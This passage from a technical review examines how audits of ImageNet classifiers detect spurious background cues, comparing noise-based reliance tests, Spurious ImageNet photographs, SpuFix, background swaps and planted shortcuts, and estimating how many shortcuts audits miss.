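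Shapley values and the least core can disagree about a region that raises the score when little of the object is visible but lowers it once the whole object is in view. Nagarajan and colleagues found that Shapley values often gave such regions more credit. On Salient ImageNet, a test like this depends on the crowd's labels and on the spurious masks, which were the less reliable ones in the Maryland check.

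*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) follows the Salient ImageNet procedure to test a system that describes features automatically. It compares the images this system generates with those from older methods, on three classes with core features and three with spurious ones. These six classes illustrate the method but are too few to measure how often it finds shortcuts.

Some studies use a single finding from the audits. Both audits flagged the water jet for "fireboat", and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) treats it as a documented shortcut in a test on fireboats and lifeboats, with 1,300 images of each.

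For 100 of their classes, the Tübingen researchers also collected photographs that show a cue without the object. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses these photographs to test whether a system can detect that an image belongs to none of the classes it was trained on.

*SpurLens* reuses only the list of 100 classes. It used GPT-4 to suggest 32 possible cues for each class, then measured which of them most affected five vision-language models. The Tübingen audit had flagged twigs for "indigo bunting", a small blue bird. In the newer test, the strongest cue for that class was a branch or a stone, depending on the model, and it changed recognition by 0 to 6.7 percentage points.

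*Corner Cases* cites both lines of work but does not use the annotators' labels. It makes its own test images from ImageNet's bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark where an object is, because masks were not good enough for some objects. The paper counts everything inside the rectangle as core, which requires no new annotation but includes any grass or water visible between an animal's legs.

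## Does the classifier rely on what annotators flagged?

The annotators' label describes where a pattern lies, but it does not measure reliance, which is how much the classifier's output changes when the pattern changes. A classifier might use the water behind a drake as weak evidence and still recognise the bird on a lawn.

Researchers have measured how much a classifier relies on a cue by adding noise to the cue, pasting it into other photographs, collecting photographs of it by itself, and removing the corresponding feature from the network.

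### Noise on the flagged region

Singla and Feizi used their masks to disturb one region of an image at a time. They decided against painting the region black, because ordinary classifiers have not trained on photographs with black patches and might fail on them for that reason alone. They added random noise instead:

noisy image = x + σ × (z ⊙ m)

Here x is the image, m is the mask, with values from 0 to 1, and z is noise drawn separately for each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so the noise is strongest where the mask is close to 1. The tests of single features used σ = 0.25. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this typically shifts them by about 64 on a 255-point scale, which makes a region grainy but leaves its contents recognisable.

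The clearest result was for "drake". A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the clean images correctly. Adding noise to any spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. Each feature had 65 test images, so these drops correspond to 27 and 3 images.

Of the 93 classes with at least one spurious feature in this first round, 34 had a gap of at least 20 points. This criterion is lenient because it only requires one spurious feature to cause a drop at least 20 points larger than one core feature did. An object usually has several recognisable parts, so noise on one part may cause only a small drop even if the classifier depends on the object as a whole. "Drake" meets a much stricter standard, since every spurious region mattered more than every core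 region.

Some regions also receive more total noise because their masks are larger. Singla and Feizi repeated the comparison with similar average amounts of noise and found similar trends.

They defined two measures to compare whole classifiers. *Core accuracy* is the classifier's accuracy when noise is added to the spurious regions, so that it has to rely on the core ones. *Spurious accuracy* is its accuracy when noise is added to the core regions. A classifier that recognises objects by their own parts should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

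Classes with the same accuracy on clean images could differ greatly on these measures. One model classified every clean image of "triumphal arch" and "ostrich" correctly. With very strong noise on the spurious regions (σ = 2), it still classified about 40% of the arches correctly but almost none of the ostriches. Averaged over classes, four standard models lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. Singla and Feizi concluded that the models did not distinguish between the two kinds of region.

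### A corrected version of the test

That conclusion did not hold up well. In 2022, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, which Singla and Feizi wrote with a third researcher, described several flaws in the comparison. The two accuracies came from different images, because an image counted towards core accuracy only if it had a spurious mask, and towards spurious accuracy only if it had a core mask. In the full dataset, 357 classes have a spurious feature and 985 have a core one. The masks also overlapped. In one example, a spurious mask centred on the background covered much of the object, so noise meant for the background damaged the object too. This overlap makes a classifier look more dependent on backgrounds than it is, and may have inflated the drake result, which came from the first version of the test.

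The corrected version uses only images with a core mask. The researchers combine an image's core masks into one, then enlarge it by replacing each pixel's value with the highest value in the 5-by-5-pixel window around it. They repeat this step for a total of 15 passes. This extends the mask by up to 30 pixels in every direction, about the width of one heatmap cell. Everything outside the enlarged mask counts as surroundings.

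A model that withstands noise well will have high core accuracy and high spurious accuracy, with little room for a gap between them. The researchers therefore divide the gap by the largest one possible and call the result *relative core sensitivity*:

RCS = (core accuracy − spurious accuracy) / (2 × min(a, 1 − a))

where a is the average of the two accuracies. For a standard ResNet-50, core accuracy is 84.47% and spurious accuracy is 57.59%, a gap of 26.88 points. Their average is 71.03%. With that average, core accuracy could be at most 100% and spurious accuracy would then be 42.06%, so the largest possible gap is 57.94 points. Dividing 26.88 by 57.94 gives 0.46. A value of 1 would mean the largest possible gap in favour of the object, and 0 would mean that noise does equal damage in both places.

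### The 42-model comparison of 2022

The researchers ran this test on 42 models, at σ = 0.25. These are six of them:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Core accuracy (%) | Spurious accuracy (%) | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.22 | 84.47 | 57.59 | 0.46 |
| Robust ResNet-50 (limit 3) | 81.98 | 76.90 | 56.26 | 0.31 |
| EfficientNet-B4 (convolutional) | 87.18 | 91.16 | 82.32 | 0.33 |
| Inception-V4 (convolutional) | 87.55 | 81.93 | 67.70 | 0.28 |
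| DeiT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 95.76 | 94.62 | 91.61 | 0.22 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (vision transformer) | 73.08 | 65.41 | 55.83 | 0.12 |

Vision transformers scored 0.23 on average and convolutional networks 0.41, so the researchers concluded that transformers were more sensitive to spurious features. CLIP transformers, which were not trained on ImageNet's labels, scored lowest. Adversarial training lowered the average score for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 had almost the same clean accuracy, but their core accuracies differed by 9 points. EfficientNet-B4 did better with noise on the surroundings than without it.

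The difference between transformers and convolutional networks is probably smaller than these scores suggest. When the average accuracy is above 50%, the score equals the difference between the error rates under the two kinds of noise, divided by their sum. Images that the model gets wrong even without noise count in both error rates, which pulls the score towards zero. DeiT-B/16 gets 4.2% of clean images wrong. Noise on the surroundings adds 1.1 points to its error rate, and noise on the object adds 4.1. If you count only these added errors, DeiT-B/16 scores about 0.57 instead of 0.22, and ResNet-50 about 0.63 instead of 0.46. Most of the convolutional networks still score higher than most of the transformers on this version, so the ranking may be right.

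The images come from ImageNet's training set, so most of these models had already trained on them, which helps explain ResNet-50's clean accuracy of 92%. CLIP was not trained on them, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of the other models.

### What noise does besides hiding a cue

The paper assumes that noise in a region should have no effect if the model does not use that region, which seems too strong. A network could ignore ordinary grass and still respond to grainy grass, because the grain activates other features. This amount of noise also leaves the water visible, so a fall in accuracy does not show what would happen if the water were gone.

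*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* addresses a general form of this problem called *missingness bias*, in which a model may react to whatever replaces the missing part of an image rather than to its absence. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 cuts an image into 196 square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. It can still make a prediction when some tokens are missing, so nothing has to replace them. The researchers remove one token at a time and record how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls. They then divide the average fall for tokens outside the object's bounding box by the average fall for those inside. A ratio above 1 means that patches of the surroundings matter more, on average, than patches of the object.

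Removing single patches avoids strange-looking replacements but will tend to miss large backgrounds. If water fills 100 patches and one is removed, the classifier can still use the other 99. The method is better suited to small cues such as watermarks.

### A fence and some water

To make their edited photographs, Wong and colleagues marked by hand where the fence or water should go, then blended in pictures of fences or water from a web search.

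With the sparse decision layer, the predictions consistently changed to "ballplayer" or "snorkel", which is strong evidence that the classifier relies on the patterns tested. Blending water into an image also hides some of the original background, which could explain why the prediction changes, but not why it changes to "snorkel" out of 1,000 classes.

With the original dense layer, the same edits changed the prediction only "in some cases". Without success rates, the size of the difference is unclear. A plausible cause is that a sparse layer bases each score on a few features, so one added pattern can change the total a lot. In a dense layer, the fence may raise the score for "ballplayer" without making it the highest. To make a claim about the original model, an auditor has to repeat the edits on that model.

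The paper also compares sparse and dense layers on film reviews. Swapping a word in a review reversed the predicted sentiment 73.1% of the time with a sparse layer and 52.2% with a dense one. The researchers chose the swaps for each layer by looking at that layer's own features, so the result shows that a sparse layer's features are a better guide to effective edits. It doesn't show how often edits found with the sparse layer also work on the dense one. The earlier experiment with toxic comments does measure that, because both layers received the same comments, and most of the effect carried over.

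### Photographs of the cue without the object

A pasted fence can look unnatural. The Tübingen researchers wanted real photographs, so for *Spurious Features Everywhere* they built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet. It has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Each photograph shows a cue flagged by the audit without the object itself, such as a feeder without a hummingbird or graffiti without a freight car.

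Most of the photographs come from OpenImages, a collection of about 9 million images. For each class, the researchers kept the images that at least two of four classifiers assigned to the class and sorted them by how strongly they activated the flagged component. Two people then had to agree that a photograph showed the cue and not the object.

The measure is an AUC for each class. It is the chance that a random ImageNet test image of the class receives a higher probability for the class than a random photograph of the cue alone. A classifier that does not depend on the cue should score close to 1. These are averages over the 100 classes:

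| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4 | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8 | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | ImageNet | 84.8 | 0.803 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | ImageNet | 81.1 | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2 | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0 | 0.917 |
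| EVA-Giant (transformer) | other large collections | 89.8 | 0.919 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Some of the cues, including flags and bird feeders, are classes there, so training on it rewards a network for telling a flag from a flagpole. That probably explains part of the improvement. Training on ImageNet afterwards usually undoes some of that improvement. ViT-B, for example, fell from 0.931 to 0.917. Even after training on both, some classes, such as "flagpole" and "bakery", remained difficult, with AUCs as low as 0.5.

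The researchers saw no clear difference between transformers and convolutional networks, whereas transformers had done worse in the noise test. But the selection of photographs makes it difficult to compare models. The researchers used only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had misclassified: the robust ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B. All four score below the standard ResNet-50, which was not used in the selection. They may depend more on these cues, or they may score lower because the photographs were selected for their mistakes.

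For the same reason, the dataset can't show how often a feeder alone would fool a classifier. To get some idea, the researchers collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, canal buildings and US flags without using a model to choose them. The robust ResNet-50 labelled 21 of the 30 as "hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole", respectively. The sample is small and the model is the one most affected by these cues, but the effect clearly does not depend on using a model to select the images.

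A high AUC can also hide a serious problem, because it measures only the order of the probabilities. Suppose that a classifier gives every photograph of a quill a probability of 0.9 for "quill" and every page of handwriting a probability of 0.6. The AUC is a perfect 1, yet the classifier will label every page as a quill. Something close to this happened with the ConvNeXt-L that had trained on both versions of ImageNet. Its AUC for "quill" was 0.93, but it labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting as quills. (The paper gives 71% in one place and 76% in another.)

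The classifier did worse on the class "puck", with an AUC of 0.69, and labelled every photograph of the cue as a puck. In many of ImageNet's pictures for this class, the puck is tiny or not visible, and hockey players fill the frame. The researchers conclude that the classifier never learned what a puck is.

### Does a fall under noise show harm?

*Spurious Features Everywhere* objects that the noise tests found no significant difference in performance and left it unclear whether the flagged features were harmful. It also argues that adding noise and masking both require accurate outlines, that a masked object can still be recognised by its shape, and that a box large enough to hide that shape covers an unrealistic amount of the picture.

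The objection is right that the noise test cannot show harm in the paper's sense, where the cue alone triggers the prediction, because every image in the test contains the object. The classifier is never tested on a pond without a duck, for example. But the claim about "no significant difference" is too broad. It fits the first study's averages but not the drake result, and the corrected test found a 27-point gap for ResNet-50.

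The two tests also target different failures. Suppose a classifier predicts "drake" only when it detects both a duck and water. It will pass the Tübingen test, because an empty pond does not trigger the prediction, but it will miss every drake on a lawn. The cow on the beach is a failure of this kind, and adding noise to the water is a reasonable, if imperfect, way to test for it. Another classifier might predict "hummingbird" when it detects either a hummingbird or a feeder. It will recognise a hummingbird anywhere, so noise on the feeder may not affect its prediction, but it will also label every empty feeder as a hummingbird. Calling only the second failure "harmful" is a choice of definition, since the first would be worse for someone who counts ducks in parks.

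*SpurLens* tested newer vision-language models with and without a cue, comparing how well they recognized an object that was present and how often they wrongly reported one that was absent. It used an object detector to sort the photographs by how clearly the cue appeared.

Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as warehouses. It was seven times as likely to report a hydrant in an empty street as in a random image without one. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects with the strongest cue present and 67.6% without it, and its false reports rose 26-fold when cues were present. A ratio like this can be large because the starting rate is small, so it does not show how common the errors are.

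Photographs with a street also differ in other ways from those without one. For example, a hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or badly lit. The researchers also report the largest effect among many candidate cues, which makes chance findings more likely, although the effects were larger than those in a random baseline. Prompts that told the models about the misleading cue did not meaningfully improve their results. All five models in the study are small, including Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest current systems.

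### Subtracting the feature from the score

If a classifier relies on a feature, removing the feature should change its predictions. SpuFix, a repair method from *Spurious Features Everywhere*, does this without retraining. The Tübingen audit had already written each class score as a sum of contributions αₗ from different components. SpuFix subtracts the contributions of the components that the labellers flagged, but only when they are positive:

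new score(c) = S(c) − Σₗ max(αₗ(x), 0), summed over the flagged components of class c

In the invented example with the feeder, the component added 5.6 to the score for "hummingbird". SpuFix subtracts that 5.6, so the score depends only on the remaining evidence. If the component is negative, SpuFix leaves the score unchanged.

For the robust ResNet-50, the mean AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, and 95 of the 100 classes improved. "Bookshop" rose from 0.332 to 0.932. An AUC below 0.5 means that the original model usually gave other shopfronts a higher "bookshop" probability than it gave real bookshops. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. The researchers regard part of this loss as a good sign, because in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam" the object is often not visible in the cropped test image, so the model could only have answered correctly by using the surroundings.

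This test is partly circular because SpuFix removes the same components that the researchers used to find the test photographs. The 30 photographs chosen without a model are a fairer test. On those, SpuFix reduced the number of wrong labels from 21 to 7, and the classifier no longer labelled any flag as a flagpole.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) removes features inside a vision transformer instead of correcting its final score. The researchers extracted features with sparse autoencoders and traced which of them led to a prediction. For "freight car", features for graffiti, containers and wheels fed into the final feature. The researchers switched off the spurious feature in each of seven ImageNet classes with known spurious cues, using one image per class to find it. The mean AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, compared with 0.917 for SpuFix, which uses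 all of a class's training images. Accuracy hardly changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%.

The results of removing flagged features are better evidence that the features themselves matter than the results of adding noise to a region, because removal acts on the feature directly. But the test was an easy one, since earlier work had already singled out the seven classes, and it does not show how often removing a flagged feature would help elsewhere.

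### Training with noise on the surroundings

Researchers can also try to prevent the reliance during training. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* takes its title from a training objective that requires a network to give the right label even when everything outside the core mask is noisy:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ; x + z ⊙ (1 − c), y) ]

Here c is the core mask, which is 1 on the object's core regions, and the noise z now has variance σ². When nobody knows where the core regions are, c can be 1 everywhere, and the objective becomes the ordinary training objective.

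The researchers tried two approximations. One adds the noise during training but leaves it out of randomly chosen batches, because networks that always trained with it did worse on clean images. The other adds a penalty when small changes to pixels outside the core mask would change the training error. The results are averages over four runs of a ResNet-50:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Core accuracy (%) | Spurious accuracy (%) | RCS |
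|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37 | 52.02 | 12.12 | 0.62 |
| Noise | 73.74 | 59.23 | 11.49 | 0.69 |
| Penalty | 75.06 | 54.37 | 12.37 | 0.63 |
| Both | 74.95 | 63.86 | 8.97 | 0.76 |

Using both raised core accuracy by 11.84 points without lowering clean accuracy. Spurious accuracy fell, so the network did not simply become more tolerant of noise in general.

However, the test uses the same kind of noise as the training. A network could learn to ignore the surroundings when they are grainy but still use them when they are clean, as they are in nearly every real photograph. Training with the penalty alone uses no noisy images, and it raised core accuracy by only 2.35 points, not much more than the variation between runs. Testing on photographs with unusual but natural backgrounds would show whether the training had reduced the network's dependence on context.

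The ordinary network in this table has an RCS of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for the ready-made ResNet-50 in the 42-model comparison. Both have the same architecture, but the researchers trained theirs on fewer images and without the usual random alterations to the images. Differences this large between training methods are a reason for caution when comparing architectures.

### From a robust model to other classifiers

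The masks for the drake test came from a robust model, but the classifier that failed was a standard ResNet-50. Spurious ImageNet also began with components of a robust model, and no other classifier in the comparison got a perfect score on it. *Spurious Features Everywhere* concludes that these cues are mainly a problem of the training set. If graffiti appears mostly on freight cars in the training photographs, it helps any network trained on them predict the freight car label.

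That is good evidence that other models use the same kinds of cues, but robust models appear to depend on them more. A robust ResNet-50 had the lowest AUC on Spurious ImageNet, by a wide margin. In the noise test, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.46, while a robust one trained with a limit of 3, as in the Maryland audit, scored 0.31. With a limit of 1, the robust version scored 0.48, so stronger adversarial training may increase the dependence. An auditor who uses a robust model to measure reliance on these cues will therefore probably overestimate how much an ordinary model relies on them.

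Agreement between models on individual photographs is also hard to judge. In one search, the researchers checked the 625 highest-ranked photographs that the robust model assigned to a class. They kept only the photographs that did not show the object and that three ordinary classifiers also assigned to the class. This left 77 photographs (12%) for "hummingbird" and 179 (29%) for "freight car". Some of the rejected photographs did show the object, so the rate of agreement on cues alone could be much higher.

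SpuFix gives another indication of how much classifiers rely on what annotators flagged. To apply it to a different classifier, the researchers find the direction in that classifier's weighted features that varies most closely with the robust model's flagged component across the class's training images, then remove the positive contributions along it. The mean AUC improved for every ImageNet classifier they tried except one, which stayed at 0.924, but the gains were usually small. A standard ResNet-50 went from 0.851 to 0.860 and EVA-Giant from 0.919 to 0.925, while the robust model gained 0.133.

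Small gains could mean that ordinary classifiers rely less on these cues, or that they spread a cue over many features, so a single direction captures only part of it. The results fit both explanations. An auditor checking a particular classifier can more easily test it on a few dozen photographs of the flagged cue without the object and a few dozen of the object without the cue.

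## Which shortcuts an audit misses

If annotators flag fences as a cue, pasting a fence into a photograph can show whether the classifier relies on it, but this test can't reveal cues the annotators missed. Someone who wants to call a classifier free of background shortcuts needs to know the audit's *recall*, the fraction of the classifier's shortcuts that the audit finds.

Nobody has a complete list of ImageNet's shortcuts, so nobody can calculate what fraction of them an audit finds. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may not discover all the spurious features. The Maryland audit eventually flagged at least one spurious feature in each of 357 classes, but that count doesn't show how many classes it should have flagged.

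### How losses multiply

An audit can miss a shortcut at three stages. The auditor may not select a feature that responds to the background cue. If the auditor does, the cue may not be visible in the display shown to annotators. If annotators do see the cue, they may decide that it is part of the object.

Suppose a classifier has 100 shortcuts, and the auditor selects a feature for 60 of them. Annotators can see the cue in 80% of those displays, which leaves 48. They place it off the object in 80% of the remaining cases, which leaves about 38. (These numbers are invented.)

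recall = 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.38

The audit misses most of the shortcuts, although no single stage loses more than 40% of them. Annotators who never misplaced a cue would raise recall only to 48%, so more careful annotation can't make up for a narrow selection of features. Selecting features for 90 of the 100 shortcuts would raise recall to 58% with the original annotators.

### Five features out of 2,048

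The Maryland workers saw five features per class, or about 0.24% of the total. These features had the largest average contributions to the class score, so their share of the influence on that score is far larger than 0.24%. But spurious features did not become rarer between rank 1 and rank 5. In the first 232 classes, Singla and Feizi found an average of 32 per rank, with at least 19 at every rank and more at ranks 4 and 5 than at the top three. If ranks 6 to 10 had the same average, inspecting them would have doubled the total. Features at those ranks usually add less to the score, except for rare cues such as the reeds beside the drakes.

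The Tübingen audit gives more direct evidence of what the Maryland audit missed. Its test set has photographs of one cue for each of 100 classes. According to *Spurious Features Everywhere*, the Maryland audit reported no spurious feature for 46 of those classes, including "hummingbird", "koala", "freight car" and "quill".

The two audits used different robust models, but the Maryland model had also learned these cues for at least three classes. It classified photographs of feeders as hummingbirds, plants as koalas and graffiti as freight cars. When the Tübingen researchers applied their method to that model, five components per class were enough to reveal the feeder, as well as hands for "king snake" and a bride, ceiling lights and trees for "groom". The five single features for "hummingbird" had mostly selected similar photographs.

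The Tübingen audit also misses some shortcuts. It flagged 233 classes and the Maryland audit flagged 357, so the Maryland audit flagged at least 124 classes that Tübingen's did not. Some of those 124 or more flags only reflect Maryland's looser criterion. Together, the audits flagged at least 403 classes.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two incomplete counts, and the same method gives a rough total here. Maryland flagged 54 of the 100 classes in the Tübingen test set. If it also found 54% of all classes with a spurious feature, the 357 it flagged imply a total of 357 / 0.54, or about 660. This assumes that the audits miss classes independently, which is probably false because both used robust ResNet-50s and heatmaps. If they tended to miss the same classes, the estimate is too low. It is also too low if they flagged different cues in the same class. But 660 is probably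 too high as a count of classes with a harmful cue, since many of Maryland's flags may be harmless.

### Cues with no feature to select

A cue can also affect the score through many features. If water raises 40 features and each adds 0.1 to the score for "drake", water adds 4.0, but all 40 may rank below the top five. A component can combine such features, which is one advantage of the Tübingen method. It is unclear how common such cues are. The standard ResNet-50 still labelled 55% of images correctly without its top ten features, so lower-ranked features could carry such cues, but this result does not show that they do.

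Some cues may have no feature in the audited model at all. Both audits used robust models, which have little reason to learn any pattern that a small adversarial change can add or remove. Suppose that one camera shifts every colour value by one step out of 255, in a fixed pattern of ups and downs. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 150,528 colour values, so the size of this pattern is

√150,528 × (1/255) ≈ 1.5

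Suppose a camera leaves a faint pattern in its photos, half the size of the largest change allowed when the Maryland model was trained (a limit of 3). An adversary could add that pattern to any training image, so it would be useless to the model as evidence of the class. A standard classifier is trained without an adversary. If most images of one class came from that camera, it could learn the pattern as a shortcut that the robust Maryland model lacks. *Spurious Features Everywhere* says that not every model will pick up every spurious correlation, though most of the cues it found carried over to other classifiers.

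### Cues without a location

Lighting, blur and image compression affect the whole picture, so none of the three answers annotators can choose fits them. Singla and Feizi warn that their approach might not work for "non-spatial" signals such as gender or race, which heatmaps and feature attacks may not show.

The audit could also miss a gender shortcut at the last stage. If a classifier separates "nurse" from "surgeon" mainly by whether the person looks like a woman, the heatmap might mark the face. Annotators would then correctly answer that a face is part of a nurse, and the audit would record the feature as core.

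*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) cites a model that used only eight background pixels from each picture in PlantVillage, a collection of leaf photographs. It was right 49% of the time, compared with 2.6% for guessing. Eight pixels are too few to show an object such as a fence or a feeder, but they probably reveal the lighting or the surface under the leaf. An annotator looking at five leaves on a plain surface would have no reason to mention either.

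Generated images may show such cues better than heatmaps do. *Diffexplainer* (2024), which explains classifiers with pictures from an image generator, includes a test with an ethnicity bias that the researchers injected into a dataset of faces. Another option is a counterfactual explanation, an altered version of a photograph that gets a different label. If the alteration has nothing to do with what the label means, the classifier may have learned a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) says that each counterfactual should ideally change a single concept, and that together they should reveal every feature the classifier uses for that image. Like other claims of coverage, the last requirement is hard to check without a list of those features.

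### A fence behind the dog

An audit can miss even a cue with a clear location. Some training photographs for "English foxhound" show a white fence. Two of the five Tübingen components for the Maryland model revealed the fence, but the five single features did not, because their heatmaps mostly marked the dog.

This has two possible explanations. All five features may respond only to the dog, in which case the feature for the fence is further down the list and the auditor didn't select it. Or one of the five may respond to both the dog and the fence, with the dog dominating the heatmap. An auditor would need to test the features on images of fences without dogs to find out. In either case, annotators who answered the question correctly would have marked all five as core.

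The purse buckle gets lost at the same stage, since it really is on the object.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers who lack such a list can create a shortcut themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image of a child before puberty, then trained a network to predict the age group. The other two shortcuts they created were vertical stripes and a blurred background.

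To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes:

spurious score = share of these images that switch to the cue's class

A network counted as relying on a cue if its score for that cue was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class.

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. One of the two groups received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings for each type of explanation.

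| What participants saw | No warning: normal model | No warning: model with shortcut | Warning: normal model | Warning: model with shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

When people had no warning, no explanation brought their median rating of the faulty model below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective when people used them. That may be slightly too harsh, since heatmaps and concept scores did lower the median by a point compared with the normal model, but a rating of 3 is hesitation and doesn't show that anyone had identified the cue. When people were warned, they rejected the faulty model only when they saw concept scores, which work only if somebody has listed the right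 concept.

When the researchers knew what to look for, heatmaps usually marked the tag, but all the methods did poorly on the blur. Heatmaps also marked the tag when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the researchers scored each heatmap's similarity to an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The simplest type of heatmap scored 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that ignored it.

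*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues. It proposes a way to score every type of explanation on the same scale when the cue is unknown.

None of these experiments tested a feature audit, which might be better at revealing the tag. An audit sorts the whole training set by a feature's value, so if a feature responds to the tag, tagged X-rays would appear at the top, and a tag in all five top images is hard to overlook. An audit would probably be much worse at revealing the blur, because five sharp dogs in front of soft backgrounds look like ordinary portraits.

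Planting a different cue in each of a hundred classes and then running a full audit would measure recall directly, but the result would probably be too high. The hospital tag was on every X-ray in its class, while a feeder is clearly visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird photographs. Researchers can also plant only cues they have thought of.

### Measuring the background without naming it

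Other methods measure how much the background matters without examining features. Xiao and colleagues replaced backgrounds with random ones and also with ones from the same class, because pasting can lower accuracy by itself. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled 96.2% of the original photographs correctly, 82.3% with another background from the same class and 76.3% with a random background. Only the 6-point difference between the two swaps measures the effect of a misleading background, since the initial 14-point drop combines damage from the editing with the loss of the object's own background.

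They also report that networks need the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. This figure comes from networks trained on the nine broad classes. It counts every image that a network got right originally and wrong on a random background, so it includes errors caused by editing damage. In a worst-case test, they found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. A single insect background could make the network label up to 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

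A background swap covers every cue in the background, however many features carry it and even if nobody could describe it. It also works directly on a standard classifier. But it doesn't identify the cue, and it leaves any cue on the object in place. The nine broad classes also hide some shortcuts. If a classifier calls a drake on a lawn a "hen", the test counts the answer as correct because both are birds. Xiao and colleagues used broad classes because too few images had the bounding boxes they needed.

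The token-based score works on single photographs. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* adds a second ratio to the ratio of averages:

M = largest fall in confidence from removing one patch outside the box / largest fall from removing one patch inside it

This can expose a watermark in a single photograph. A feature audit would probably miss it unless similar watermarks appeared in many images of the class. On images that all three tested models classified correctly, M averaged 0.64 for a transformer trained with labels in the usual way. It averaged 0.35 and 0.68 for two transformers of the same design that were first trained without labels, so M depends heavily on the training method.

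"Space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the highest scores for all three models. The first two also stood out in the feature audits, which is reassuring because the methods are so different.

The scores for small objects call for caution, however. If a ping-pong ball covers one patch, M compares the largest of 195 values outside the box with the single value inside it. Even if removing a patch had purely random effects, the largest fall would be outside the box 195 times out of 196. Some boxes are also wrong, such as one that covers only a few plants in a field of rapeseed. The researchers also left out 11,221 of about 50,000 images because the box filled almost the whole picture.

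### Patches of farmland

Dalal and colleagues start from an even simpler test, which their group ran in earlier work. The group trained classifiers on whole agricultural photographs, then tested them on 20-by-20-pixel patches from the corners and the centre. Accuracy was between 85.6% and 92.4% on WeedCrop, which has two classes. On PlantDoc, which has 27, it was between 2.0% and 7.1%, close to the 3.7% expected from guessing.

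This test can pick up lighting and camera differences that no annotator would name, but its baseline is too low when classes differ in size. If 80% of the photographs belong to one class, a classifier that always answers with that class is right 80% of the time. Dalal and colleagues say that class imbalance explained part of the effect but not all of it.

Their 2026 study examined which visual properties of the patches the networks respond to. A program described units at three depths of four networks by measured properties such as edges and texture. A description passed if new patches that fitted it activated the unit clearly more than other patches did. Overall, 27.4% of the tested pairs of a unit and a property type passed. The rate was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deepest ones, which are roughly the layers people examine in feature audits.

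People might still be able to describe the deep units. Deep layers tend to respond to objects and their parts, and the program could only describe simpler properties. For recall, it matters more that heavy use of context did not make units easier to describe. Cassava, a dataset with strong context bias, had the lowest pass rate at 19.2%, while sugarcane, with moderate bias, had the highest at 40.5%. If the same holds for human annotators, a short list of background descriptions would be poor evidence that a classifier makes little use of the background.

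### Using both kinds of test

A feature audit can find shortcuts that these measurements miss. The feeder appears with one class in a thousand, so it would hardly change the average result of a background swap. Removing patches or adding noise might not expose it either while the bird is in view. An audit can also find graffiti on a freight car, which a background swap would probably treat as part of the car. It also gives the auditor a description, such as "bird feeder", that someone can use to collect test photographs.

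The measurements can help check whether an audit is complete. An auditor could paste the objects from photographs of one class onto new backgrounds and record how far accuracy falls, then edit only the cues that annotators named out of the original photographs and measure again. If accuracy falls much less after the second edit, and pasting alone doesn't explain the difference, the classifier is probably using something in the background that the annotators did not find.

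## Sparse-autoencoder features and machine annotators

The Maryland crowd workers needed 25,000 answers to judge only five features per class. Since 2024, many researchers have replaced single units with sparse-autoencoder features, which should be easier to describe. Many also use a language model or a vision-language model to write the descriptions, which makes it practical to inspect more features.

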